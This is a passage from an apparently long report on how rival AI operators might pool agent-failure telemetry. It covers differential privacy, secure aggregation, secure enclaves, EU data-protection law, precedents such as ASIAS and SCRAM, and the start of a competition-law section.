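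The private version adds Laplace noise with a scale of 2Δ/ε to both the sum and the threshold, where Δ is the most that one observation can change a score. Only the time of the alarm becomes public. Xie and Zhang proved that, when the intervals between false alarms are long, the private test is about as fast as the ordinary one if ε is at least 2Δ. For smaller ε, their upper limit on the delay grows in proportion to 2Δ/ε. In one simulation with 2Δ equal to 0.8, the delays for ε values of 0.8 and 1 were close to those without privacy.

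Applying the test to the pooled series would hide any operator's count for any single minute. With an ε of 1, the pool would have to limit each minute's score to between −0.25 and 0.25. If it accepts one false alarm in 740 minutes, Xie and Zhang's formula gives a detection delay of about half an hour for a fault that adds 60 failures a minute. Without privacy, the same fault would usually show within a minute or two. Detecting it from published totals with noise of 566 would take about 13 hours of averaging. A private alarm is therefore a reasonable compromise for lasting faults but much too slow for a flash crash.

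*Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) extends the test to several streams, of which an unknown number may be affected. Each stream has its own running sum, and the alarm depends on the noisy total of these sums. This suits a pool well because each operator could compute its own sum, and since no sum is ever negative, a fall in failures at B couldn't cancel a rise at A.

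In simulations with five streams and ε values of 0.2 and 0.4, the private test was only moderately slower than the ordinary one. With an ε of 1, it raised the alarm shortly after the attack began in recorded traffic from nine compromised household devices, including doorbells, thermostats and security cameras. The test has to limit extreme scores to keep the sensitivity finite, which discards some of the evidence, much as a contribution cap does.

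A new pool would struggle to meet the conditions behind these results. Both tests require the operators to know in advance how the data behave before and after a fault, and operators have few recorded failures to learn from. The theory assumes that successive observations are independent, while a warning based on slow recovery relies on correlation between them. The simulations tested shifts in the average, not rises in autocorrelation. Each test protects a single observation, so a user with failures in many minutes gets less protection than the stated ε suggests. After an alarm, the pool has to restart the test, which uses another ε of its privacy budget.

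### Judging a privacy claim

An operator learns very little from the claim "our totals are differentially private, with an ε of 1", because it could have any of the six meanings in the table above. The period and the protected party matter as much as ε. Near and Darais consider this *unit of privacy* more important in many ways than ε and recommend starting from user-level protection. They also warn against comparing guarantees with different units or different values of δ.

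Their other checks cover the system around the formula, including who sees the data before the noise is added, whether the software generates the noise correctly, and whether its running time or other side effects can leak information. They strongly recommend well-tested software libraries over custom code. A breach of the stored raw logs would make the guarantee worthless. Publishing exact totals of the same data would not weaken the guarantee for the noisy totals, but the noise would not protect the exact ones. A pool that gives its members noisy totals and sends exact ones to an emergency team must therefore assess the risk of the exact release separately.

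NIST released the final guidelines, with more precise wording, in March 2025. In the announcement, NIST scientist Gary Howarth noted that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise, which fits a pool of five. He also said there was no simple answer to balancing privacy with usefulness. In 2025, NIST drafted a plan for a public registry of differential privacy deployments to give newcomers a basis for comparison. Howarth gave an approximate launch date of August 2026 in his slides.

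## Who runs the computation: federated analytics, secure hardware and trusted third parties

A privacy technique protects data only once it has been applied. If a contractor sees operator A's log before anyone adds masks or noise, A has to rely on the contractor's honesty. The operators therefore have to decide where to count the data, who handles it along the way and who would notice a false total.

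### Federated analytics

*Federated analytics* means computing statistics on the machines that hold the data and sending out only summaries for somebody to combine. Google Research introduced it in 2020, according to *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025). In Google's system, each phone runs a query on its own data, and engineers see only the combined results. In a telemetry pool, A would run the query on its own servers and send out the number 400.

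Federated analytics refers only to where the computation happens. Five operators that computed their own counts and emailed them to a coordinator every minute would be doing it. Whoever collects the summaries can read each of them unless secure aggregation hides them, and the published result can expose a contributor unless differential privacy or some other limit prevents it. A system may include both protections, one or neither. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Confidential Federated Computations* that basic systems need not include differential privacy and offer limited protection against a malicious company running the server.

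We can compare the possible arrangements by following one number, the total of 1,000 failed calls for the minute that began at 14:05, from the operators' logs to publication.

### A third party with the full logs

A *trusted third party* is an independent body that receives the operators' data and releases only agreed results. In the simplest version, each operator sends the body a copy of every record of a failed call. Operator A sends 400 records for 14:05, each with a time, an error type, the name of the tool and identifiers for the agent and the conversation. The body checks that all five operators define failure the same way, counts the records and publishes the total, 1,000, within seconds.

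The main advantage is that the body can answer questions nobody thought of in advance. If the total jumps, it can look up which tool failed first, or whether the trouble began with one customer's agents on several platforms. This helps when nobody yet knows which statistics give a useful warning. The body can also catch some false reports, for example by comparing A's records of a shared tool with everyone else's.

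In return, the operators have to trust the body completely. One dishonest employee could read everything, pass B's figures to A or publish a false total. The five operators produce 1.44 million failure records a day, so a body that keeps them for 30 days holds about 43 million. An intruder could steal all of them, and a court could order the body to hand them over.

### A third party with only the counts

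Operator A could instead count its own failures and send the body only the number 400. An intruder or a court would then get 7,200 numbers a day and no conversation identifiers. But the operators want to hide these numbers from one another, so they still have to trust the body with their business secrets.

Because the body sees each operator's series separately, it can easily work out which pairs of operators have figures that rise and fall together. It can also apply the p% rule, which requires the true figures. To find out which tools failed, it would have to send a new query for the operators to run on their own logs, which works only if all five have kept the right fields. False reports are harder to catch, since nobody outside A sees the records behind its count.

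### Two servers and a draft internet standard

With two servers that don't collude, nobody outside A needs to see its count at all. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, set out a standard way to do this, known as DAP. The 14:05 total would come about as follows:

1. A encrypts one share of its 400 for each server. It sends both to the first server, the Leader, which forwards the second share to the other server, the Helper, without being able to read it.
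2. A attaches a cryptographic proof that its number lies in an agreed range, say 0 to 10,000. The servers check the proof together without learning the number.
3. A Collector, here the pool's own office, receives each server's sum of shares and combines the two into 1,000.

The proof stops A from entering −20 or a million, but not a plausible false count. Secrecy needs only one honest server, but either server can falsify the total. An intruder who breaks into one server finds random numbers, and a court seeking A's count would have to compel disclosure from both. The two sets of shares must be kept separate, however. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that a cloud company storing both sets unencrypted can reassemble every measurement.

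Some of DAP's rules suit a small pool well. The servers use each report only once, release each batch only once and reject reports that arrive after the release. They also withhold the result until they have a minimum number of reports. If five operators, A to E, each send one report a minute and the minimum is five, the servers release no total when an operator is missing, so nobody can compare totals with and without A. The servers would have to check who sent each report, because otherwise E could send two and make up for a missing report from D.

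These rules also prevent later queries on the same reports, so the operators would have to run any new query on their own logs. DAP can't make a total from only five operators safe to publish. Geoghegan and colleagues state that reasonable privacy requires many participants, and they leave the minimum batch size and any use of differential privacy to each deployment.

DAP grew out of browser telemetry. Engineers from Divvi Up (a service that runs aggregation servers), Cloudflare and the browser maker Mozilla started work on it in February 2021, according to Divvi Up's *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*. Mozilla announced in 2023 that it would collect some Firefox telemetry through DAP, with Divvi Up running one of the servers. The protocol does not specify a value of ε for such uses. A separate draft by Mozilla's Thomson (2026) adds support for differential privacy, so that browsers can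 help advertisers measure whether their advertisements work.

DAP is not yet a finished standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published version 20 of the draft on 21 October 2026. Its working group has reached consensus, but the draft still needs a write-up, an expert review and another revision, and it depends on another unfinished document. The group had planned to submit DAP for publication in December 2023. A pool that adopts DAP now might have to update its software when the final text appears.

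### A secure enclave

A *secure enclave* is protected hardware that runs verifiable code on data the hardware's owner cannot read. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's administrator should see only meaningless data. Google's engineers call the enclave a trusted execution environment.

The operators need proof that the enclave is running the right program before they send it anything. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes the method, *remote attestation*. In the pool, it would work like this:

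1. The operators agree on a program that adds up their counts. They publish its code with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a "quote", a statement of the hash signed with a key that the chip maker vouches for.
3. A checks the signature and compares the hash with the agreed one. If they match, A encrypts its 400 so that only the enclave can decrypt it.
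4. The enclave adds the five counts and releases only the total.

The program could also apply the p% rule, calculate correlations between operators or add noise without showing anyone the individual counts. It could even work on full logs. A simple sum would be ready within seconds.

Google runs the best-documented system of this kind. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a phone attaches an access policy to each encrypted upload. The policy lists the programs that may process the data, the values of ε and δ, and how often the programs may use the upload. A key service, which also runs in an enclave, gives decryption keys only to the listed programs. Phones upload data only if the key service's software and the policy appear in a public log, so Google can't show different software to different users.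 Five operators could get the same assurance by comparing hashes with one another.

The policy doesn't have to fix the exact query, so analysts can run new queries on data that phones have already uploaded, provided that the approved noise is added to the answers and the policy's limit on uses hasn't been reached. Once the key expires, the data become unreadable. Google couldn't get around the limit by restarting the service to erase its record of past uses, because a restart would also destroy the keys, which are in the same memory.

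The system's differential privacy covers a single upload, so the protection in a pool would depend heavily on what each operator put in an upload. If A uploaded each failed call separately, the guarantee would hide only single calls. Uploading one count a minute would hide A's total for that minute but require far more noise. Cheu and colleagues plan to let customers protect other units, such as everything one user does in a week.

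They also show that a setting in the program can leak data. Google's software picks the contribution cap automatically from a sample of the uploads, and adds noise to that choice as well as to the total. Without noise in the choice, an attacker could surround a real upload with fake ones chosen so that the cap depended on the real one. Suppose the pool published a cap equal to the median of the five counts. If B and C entered 0 and D and E entered 10,000, the cap would equal A's exact count, 400, however much noise the total contained.

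### What Google measures

In October 2025, Lagzdin and Ramage announced in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that Google was using the system to study generative AI features on phones. One application, according to Cheu and colleagues, sorts transcripts from the Recorder app by topic. A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, classifies the transcripts inside an enclave, one upload at a time, and Google sees only noisy totals for each topic.

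Google's slides for a USENIX conference in June 2026 give an ε of 1 per user for discovering which labels occur, which is strong protection by the standards of deployed systems. The slides also list a limit of about 100,000 inputs per batch, and give speed and memory as significant obstacles to using larger models. Adding up five counts would not require a language model or a large batch.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a related method for chatbot conversations. The method groups similar conversations, extracts keywords from each group and has a language model summarise them, with differential privacy covering the whole process. These summaries are closer to what an AI operator might want to learn about its agents than counts of failed calls are.

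Google's and Mozilla's systems combine data from one company's users, not from rivals, and mainly protect people from the company that collects the data. Firefox users can't negotiate over the software, while five operators can inspect it, demand changes or refuse to join. But combining operator A's data with data from only four others doesn't conceal it the way combining one person's data with that of 100,000 others can. The deployments show that the technology works at scale, but they don't show whether rivals would accept what it publishes.

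### Attacks on enclaves

Operators who use an enclave have to trust the chip instead of the server's administrator. In autumn 2025, several university teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could insert a cheap device between the processor and its memory. They used it to read protected data and, in some cases, to extract the keys that sign attestation quotes. An attacker with such a key can run any program and pass it off as the approved one. The attacks affected the Intel and AMD technologies that Google's system is based on. Intel and AMD do not include physical attacks of this kind among the threats their enclaves are meant to protect against.

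That exclusion is a problem for a pool, because some AI companies also run data centres for others. If A hosted the enclave, one of the parties with the strongest motive to attack it would have physical access to it. Cheu and colleagues also assume that the chip maker and the company running the service are independent, which wouldn't be true if an operator hosted the enclave on chips it had designed.

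Other attacks need no device and instead use *side channels*, which are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as its running time, its pattern of memory use or the size of an encrypted file. If each operator uploaded its failure records encrypted, A's file would be about eight times as long as E's, and the host could estimate how many records each file held without decrypting anything. Padding all files to the same length would prevent this, but timing and memory patterns are harder to hide. Google's 2025 system did not yet protect against side channels. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) addresses this problem.

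### Choosing an arrangement

| | Third party with full logs | Third party with counts | Two servers (DAP) | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What A sends for 14:05 | 400 records | The number 400 | Two shares of 400 | 400, or its records, encrypted |
| Who could read it | The third party | The third party | Both servers acting together | Someone who defeats the hardware or exploits a flaw in the program |
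| Who could falsify the total | The third party | The third party | Either server | Someone who defeats the hardware or exploits a flaw in the program |
| What a breach or court order would expose | All stored records | Every operator's counts | Random numbers from one server, all counts from both | Encrypted data, if the hardware holds |
| Time to a result | Seconds | Seconds | Seconds | Seconds for a sum |
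| Unforeseen questions | Yes, while it keeps the logs | Only about the counts, or through a new query to the operators | Only through a new query to the operators | Yes, if the access policy allows them |

Under any of the four arrangements, an operator can enter false data, and a court could order A to disclose its own logs.

Two servers look like the best choice for computing one total a minute, since secrecy then doesn't depend on a single company or a single chip. An enclave is more attractive if the operators expect to ask many new questions. The operators could also put each of the two servers in an enclave, using chips from different makers, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. It would be cheaper for each operator to keep its own logs for a few months and answer new questions by sending new sums.

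### Whether shared data are personal data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation covers only personal data. The leading case on whether coded data count as personal concerns the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After it intervened in Banco Popular in 2017, the SRB invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, each with a random code that only the SRB could match to a name. Some commenters complained that the SRB's privacy notice did not mention Deloitte.

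The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in September 2025. The CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) interprets the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the CJEU reads their definition of personal data in the same way as the one that binds companies. Three of its findings matter for a telemetry pool:

- Coded data are not personal data for everyone in all cases. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which held the key. They might not be for Deloitte, provided that it could neither undo the coding nor identify people by cross-checking with other information. Identification doesn't count as a realistic risk if the law forbids it or if it would take disproportionate effort.
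- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the SRB's position when it collected the comments. It therefore had to disclose Deloitte's role even if the comments were anonymous to Deloitte.
- If a recipient passes coded data to somebody who can reasonably identify the people concerned, the data are personal data for that transfer and for anything the new recipient does with them.

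The CJEU sent the case back to the lower court, so it did not finally decide whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance that builds on the ruling. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of intermediary. One that decides independently what to do with the data, such as a research institute, can judge from its own position whether the data is personal. One that works on a company's behalf must treat the data as personal if that company can identify the people. The CJEU did not lay down this second rule, which is the EDPB's own reading of the law's purpose. Public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

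Suppose A replaces the conversation identifiers in its logs with codes and sends the logs to a contractor that the operators have instructed to count failures. A can still identify its users, so under the draft the logs are also personal data for the contractor, and the contractor must meet the legal duties of a data processor. For an independent institute that chose its own research questions, the same logs might be anonymous data. They would no longer be anonymous if all five operators used the same code for the same user, as they might to enforce a joint contribution cap. In a similar EDPB example, several websites send an advertising company a common code for each visitor. The data are personal because the company can single people out and treat them differently without knowing their names.

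Neither the ruling nor that example deals with secret shares, but the same reasoning makes it fairly clear that A's total of 400 failures across many users is normally not personal data, and that splitting it into shares can't make it so. There are exceptions. The EDPB warns that some techniques can extract information about individuals from aggregates, and if only one self-employed customer on E uses a certain tool, E's failure count for that tool describes that person.

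If A instead split a separate count for each user, every share would look random to the server that held it. A server that only added numbers on the operators' instructions would still have to treat the shares as personal data under the draft, because A could identify the users. The argument that the shares were anonymous would be stronger for an independent server, but would depend on how likely the two servers were to combine them. A contract forbidding this would help only as a supplement to technical safeguards, and the EDPB cautions against relying on a supposed lack of motive to combine them. It is safest for each operator to add up its users' failures before any data leaves its systems. This step still needs a legal basis, because the operator is processing personal data to produce the anonymous total.

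The definition of personal data may change. The European Commission has proposed writing its interpretation of the ruling into law through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital legislation. In February 2026, the EU's data protection bodies responded to the proposal with what the National Law Review called "marked unease". *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the Commission's approach in a document dated 20 February.

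## What existing pools among rivals have achieved

Competing companies pooled confidential information long before they could use cryptography to do it. Most of their pools rely on a trusted third party and strict rules on how members may use the results. The closest precedent for a telemetry pool is a US aviation programme that analyses flight data from nearly every airline in the country. A few smaller pools have used encryption, and AI companies have recently begun to exchange security information. None of these pools produces a joint statistic every minute, as operators A to E would need.

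### Threat warnings among competitors

An *ISAC*, or information sharing and analysis center, lets firms in one sector exchange security information. The idea goes back to President Clinton's 1998 directive encouraging the private owners of essential services to warn one another about attacks. Financial firms set up one of the first ISACs in 1999. Others now serve sectors such as water and healthcare, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

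Members mostly exchange *threat indicators*, which are traces that help others recognise an attack, such as an internet address, the fingerprint of a malicious file or the wording of a fraudulent email. Rules differ between ISACs, but members can typically submit reports anonymously. A colour code called the Traffic Light Protocol sets how widely recipients may share a report. Red limits it to the people in the exchange, amber also allows sharing within their own organisation and with clients who need it, green allows sharing with the wider security community, and clear allows publication.

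Suppose operator A reports that a certain address is attacking its agents. C can search its own logs for that address within minutes, even if nobody else contributes anything, and the report reveals nothing about how much business A does. C can do little with a failure count such as A's 400 alone. The pool also needs A's counts on quiet days as a baseline for judging bad ones, and those counts can reveal how much business A does. ISACs show that rivals will share information about a common enemy, which is easier than sharing continuous measurements of their own performance.

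There is little evidence that this sharing prevents attacks, and participation can be fragile. The US government runs a related system, Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes indicators between agencies, companies and ISACs. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through it had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Even a high number would not show that the indicators had helped anyone stop an attack.

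Legal exposure also affects what members will discuss. A federal council for critical infrastructure used to protect companies from liability for group discussions of incidents. Its 2026 replacement omits that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, the healthcare ISAC's chief security officer, wants the government to address the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

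### Flight data from competing airlines

The aviation programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), grew out of an earlier safety campaign, which its *About* pages trace to two airliner crashes in 1996 that killed 340 people. A White House commission then told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. The government and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied past accidents and proposed voluntary remedies. The team reported an 83% fall by 2007. With so few accidents left to study, it needed to find hazards in ordinary flights, so the FAA and the industry launched ASIAS that October.

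Airlines contribute flight recordings and employees' reports of safety problems to ASIAS. MITRE, a not-for-profit that runs research centres for the US government, combines them with radar tracks, weather data and air traffic procedures. ASIAS therefore relies on a trusted third party that holds full logs, the arrangement that requires the most trust from contributors.

ASIAS has nevertheless attracted almost the whole industry. It started with seven airlines by its own count, though McCollum's article for MITRE, *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, reports that four initially agreed to share data. Fifteen years later, 46 airlines, which accounted for over 99% of US airline operations, were contributing. The ASIAS home page currently lists 45 commercial carriers, 161 operators of business, private and on-demand flights, and 17 helicopter operators.

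Several rules make this acceptable to rivals. According to ASIAS's *About* pages, participation is voluntary, and stakeholders may use the information only to deal with system-wide safety problems, never to punish anyone. MITRE removes identifying details such as the names in safety reports. Each airline still owns the data it submits, and no other member can access them directly. The FAA pays for the programme. NBAA (2017), the business aviation trade association, credits MITRE's unusual position with reassuring operators that worry about privacy.

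Since 2010, contributing airlines have also been able to compare their own safety figures with an anonymised industry-wide norm. If all members were of similar size, then by the formula from Baccarini and colleagues, one airline would gain about 0.017 bits of information about another from a total across 45 airlines, compared with 0.21 bits in a pool of five operators. The biggest airlines would be more exposed, just as A is.

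The programme's first study, which ended in 2008, examined the cockpit alarm that warns pilots of a collision with the ground. Pilots considered some of these warnings in hilly areas wrong or overcautious, and too many false alarms could have taught them to ignore a real one. MITRE's analysts combined several sources of data to identify the conditions that set off the alarm when aircraft were in no danger. The analysis led to three countermeasures, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team adopted the first ones in 2009.

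MITRE's analysts have also used the detailed records for questions that arose later. In 2019, the year regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, the analysts searched the data for signs that the aircraft's stabiliser, which controls the pitch of the nose, had moved without a command. In 2015, eight years after the programme's launch, member airlines agreed to let analysts link different records of the same flight. A 2021 study of faulty signals from the radio system that guides landing aircraft depended on those links.

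The programme works slowly. ASIAS began to study the risk of midair collisions in 2008. At Denver, where aircraft approach two parallel runways side by side, the remedy was to angle the approach path to one runway by three degrees, which keeps the aircraft further apart. The airport adopted it in 2022, after what ASIAS calls a decade-long effort. A fault that spreads between AI platforms in minutes would be over well before such a process began.

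### How much safety has pooling flight data added?

The 83% fall in fatal accidents came before ASIAS existed, so it is not evidence for the programme. Better evidence comes from 2014, when the Commercial Aviation Safety Team first adopted safety measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without waiting for an accident or incident. The measures dealt with aircraft that strayed from their assigned departure routes, and they show that pooled data can expose a hazard early enough for people to act. Nearly all US airlines belong to the pool, so there is no comparable outside group for estimating how many accidents it has prevented.

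The promise not to punish contributors may also limit how regulators can use the data. In 2013, the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had made progress with ASIAS, but that it lacked advanced capabilities and safety inspectors had little access to its confidential data. Congress ordered a follow-up review in 2018. A summary reposted by the International Federation of Airworthiness reports progress since 2013.

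Even a mature system for collecting data can fail to prevent an accident. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington on the approach to Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Flying magazine reports that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times between October 2021 and December 2024, and extremely close in 85 of those cases.

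The data existed, but the FAA largely reviewed the encounters one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, according to Jana Price of the US accident investigation board, the NTSB. "The pattern was missed," she said, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. Price also told the board that air traffic staff feared retaliation for filing reports. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the accident included the FAA's failure to regularly review helicopter routes and available data. In its final report, the NTSB also partly blamed poor information-sharing between the FAA and the Department of Defense, according to FedScoop.

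Price (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board, that ASIAS provided the first estimates of close encounters near the airport and that later estimates conflicted with them. The investigators had to set up a group to document which data could have indicated the risk, who had access to it and how they had used it. Operators A to E would also get conflicting counts if one counted every retry as a failed call and another counted only the last. They would need a common definition of a failed call before they started, and somebody with the duty and authority to respond when the total rose.

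### Cyber losses and salaries under encryption

Companies have been less willing to entrust a third party with figures on their losses from cyberattacks. They often refused to take part because intruders could steal the figures or staff could release them by accident, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. MIT researchers built a system called SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) to avoid this problem.

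Each company encrypts its figures and sends them to a server. The server uses *homomorphic encryption* to add them up without decrypting them, and returns an encrypted total. Every participant must help decrypt the total before anyone can read it.

The SCRAM pilot of 2020, unlike the SEPIA replay, used data that companies were actually keeping secret from one another. Six large companies compared their use of 171 security measures and pooled data on their losses from 49 incidents. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments* reports that the three most costly kinds of security failure, including failure to prevent malware attacks, each led to total losses of more than $1 million.

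Vumetric's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* (2020) also found, more surprisingly, that attackers who communicated through unauthorised ports caused heavy losses, even though all the companies said they blocked such ports. Either the blocks had gaps or somebody had neglected them. A company that had suffered no such attack could learn from the total that a defence it relied on was failing at other companies, without learning which ones.

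SCRAM provides input privacy but not output privacy, so a total to which only one company contributed would expose that company's loss. The unlocking rule gives every company a veto over the release of a result. That is reassuring in a study that runs once, but in a pool that publishes every minute, one operator's outage would block the total for everyone.

Recruitment was also a problem. The MIT team reported that many of the companies it approached were interested, but wanted to see the results of the first computation before contributing data. The first companies to contribute therefore take the risk before anyone knows whether the results are useful.

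A study of pay in Boston recruited far more participants. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the mayor's office and local employers, wanted to measure the gap between men's and women's earnings. Employers had promised to help but did not want to hand over their payroll figures, which could embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits. Researchers at Boston University therefore built a web page where employers entered their figures by sex, ethnic group and type of job. As in other two-server designs, the page split each number between the university and the Council so that neither could read it alone.

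For its 2016 report, the Council combined data on about 112,600 employees of 69 employers and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned. The following year, 114 employers with about 166,700 employees took part, and the figure was 76 cents. The one-cent difference does not show that the gap widened, because so many employers had joined in between.

The Boston study shows that ordinary organisations can use secure aggregation without specialised staff, and that a public body and a university can run the two servers that must not collude. Joining was also easy because employers did not have to be online at the same time. But the study produced a snapshot of pay that nobody needed within minutes. Its main benefit was a measurement that had not existed before. The cryptography could not be used to determine whether that measurement led employers to pay women more.

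### What AI companies share

So far, AI companies exchange only warnings. The Frontier Model Forum says it built legal and technical safeguards into its 2025 sharing agreement to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Members may use shared information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. A warning statistic would fit well under one of them, improving systems that detect anomalous behaviour, but the agreement doesn't cover routine measurements.

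After the first year, the Forum reported that the exchange had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies. It gave no figures or examples, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvements were. The Forum considers voluntary sharing better suited than compulsory incident reports to near misses and early signs of trouble, and warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report to a regulator.

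In 2026, the Forum also became a channel for dealing with unauthorised model copying. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are sharing information to detect distillation attempts that violate their terms of service, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). A copier could spread its questions over many accounts at several companies so that no company saw an unusual volume. This exchange is therefore the closest thing in AI to a search for patterns across rivals.

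The exchange still differs from a telemetry pool because the companies are looking for particular culprits and so have a reason to compare accounts and methods, whereas the operators in a telemetry pool need only totals. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, predicts that antitrust law will limit the exchange because the sharing could involve large amounts of user data or information relevant to prices. The companies have published no results.

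The US government has made little visible progress on an ISAC for AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security to share information about threats to AI systems. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. IT-ISAC, the ISAC for information technology, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the existing ISACs could do the job.

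In February 2026, Nick Andersen of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA told reporters that the plan was a "pre-decisional memo" with no launch date. He said the government wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. There has been no public sign since that the AI-ISAC has opened.

In June 2026, President Trump instead ordered the creation of a clearinghouse in which AI developers and providers of essential services coordinate how they find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. The Treasury leads it, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* notes that it resembles the proposed AI-ISAC.

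The White House announced the launch of an AI and cybersecurity coordination group in July (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*). Experts consider the government's promises for the programme, called Gold Eagle, overblown, but think it could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

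It is also unclear which agency would run an AI-ISAC. AI is not among the 16 sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a nonprofit group wants to change that and put CISA in charge of the sector's cybersecurity, but that a former homeland security official expects a turf war. By November, CISA was absent from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

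Public records show no AI body that yet pools continuous telemetry from rival operators. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, but judging by The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, it would not pool telemetry either. It could still help by setting a common definition of a failed agent call.

### What the working pools have in common

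| Pool | What members share | Who holds the data | Speed | Protection for contributors | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACs | Threat indicators and incident reports | The centre and the members that receive them | Minutes to days | Anonymous submission, limits on passing items on | Wide use, but little proof of attacks prevented |
| ASIAS | Flight recordings and safety reports | MITRE | Months to years | Removal of names, no punishment, no access for rivals | Documented hazards and remedies |
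| SCRAM | Security measures and cyber losses | Each company, with encrypted copies on a server | One-off study | Encryption, and every company must unlock the result | New findings from six companies |
| Boston wage study | Pay by sex, ethnic group and type of job | Each employer, with masked data at two organisations | Periodic surveys | Neither organisation can read the data alone | A pay gap measured across up to 114 employers in its first two reports |
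| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | The members that receive them | As members report | Nine permitted uses, legal and technical safeguards | Improvements reported without figures |

ASIAS, SCRAM and the Boston study all produced findings that no participant could have made alone. They used very different technology, but in each case the participants agreed on a narrow purpose and could not read one another's submissions. Cryptography was not essential. Airlines trusted MITRE with detailed records because it did not compete with them and the rules prevented anyone from using the records against them. Five AI operators might accept a similar body if they could find one without commercial ties to any of them.

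ASIAS and the Boston study also started small and grew once members had seen results. Operators A to E could do the same, starting with a single total that reveals little, such as the sum of their deviations from their own averages, and adding detail later. With so few firms in the market, though, they can't start with a small group and still have many contributors to mask each firm's data.

These similarities may help explain why the pools succeeded, but failed pools leave fewer records, and some of them may have had the same features. The successful pools also had time to check their results before releasing them. MITRE's analysts can spend months on a finding, and the Boston researchers could examine a total before publishing it. A pool that publishes every minute has no time for such a review, so its members would have to agree in advance on what it may release and who must act on a warning.

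## When sharing information with rivals breaks competition law

Even if a pool protects privacy, competition law may limit what it can release. An exchange of information between rivals can be illegal even if they never discuss prices and agree to nothing beyond the exchange itself. Its legality depends on how the information changes the way they compete.

### How information alone can weaken competition

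Suppose operator A's agents complete a million tasks a month, and A charges 10 cents for each task, which costs it 6 cents. A earns $40,000 a month. If it cuts its price to 9 cents and doubles its business at its rivals' expense, it earns 3 cents on two million tasks, or $60,000 a month. Once the rivals match the cut, A is back to one million tasks and earns only $30,000 a month. Over a year, A makes more money by cutting its price if the rivals take more than four months to respond, and less if they respond sooner.

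Anything that helps rivals notice a price cut sooner therefore makes A less likely to try one. Customers keep paying 10 cents, even though nobody has agreed to keep the price there. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts are the main threat to collusion, so firms that want to keep prices high need a way to detect them.

The pooled series could help an operator detect a rival's price cut, because it reveals shifts in market share. If operator B's count falls from 300 failed calls a minute to 260 while the total stays at 1,000 and failure rates are steady, B has reason to look for a price cut by a rival, even though it hasn't seen any other operator's count.

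Information can also make firms compete harder. A company that discovers its costs are above average has a reason to reduce them, and an operator that learns a rival is having trouble may go after the rival's customers. For this reason, neither US nor EU law bans all exchanges.

### What US courts look for

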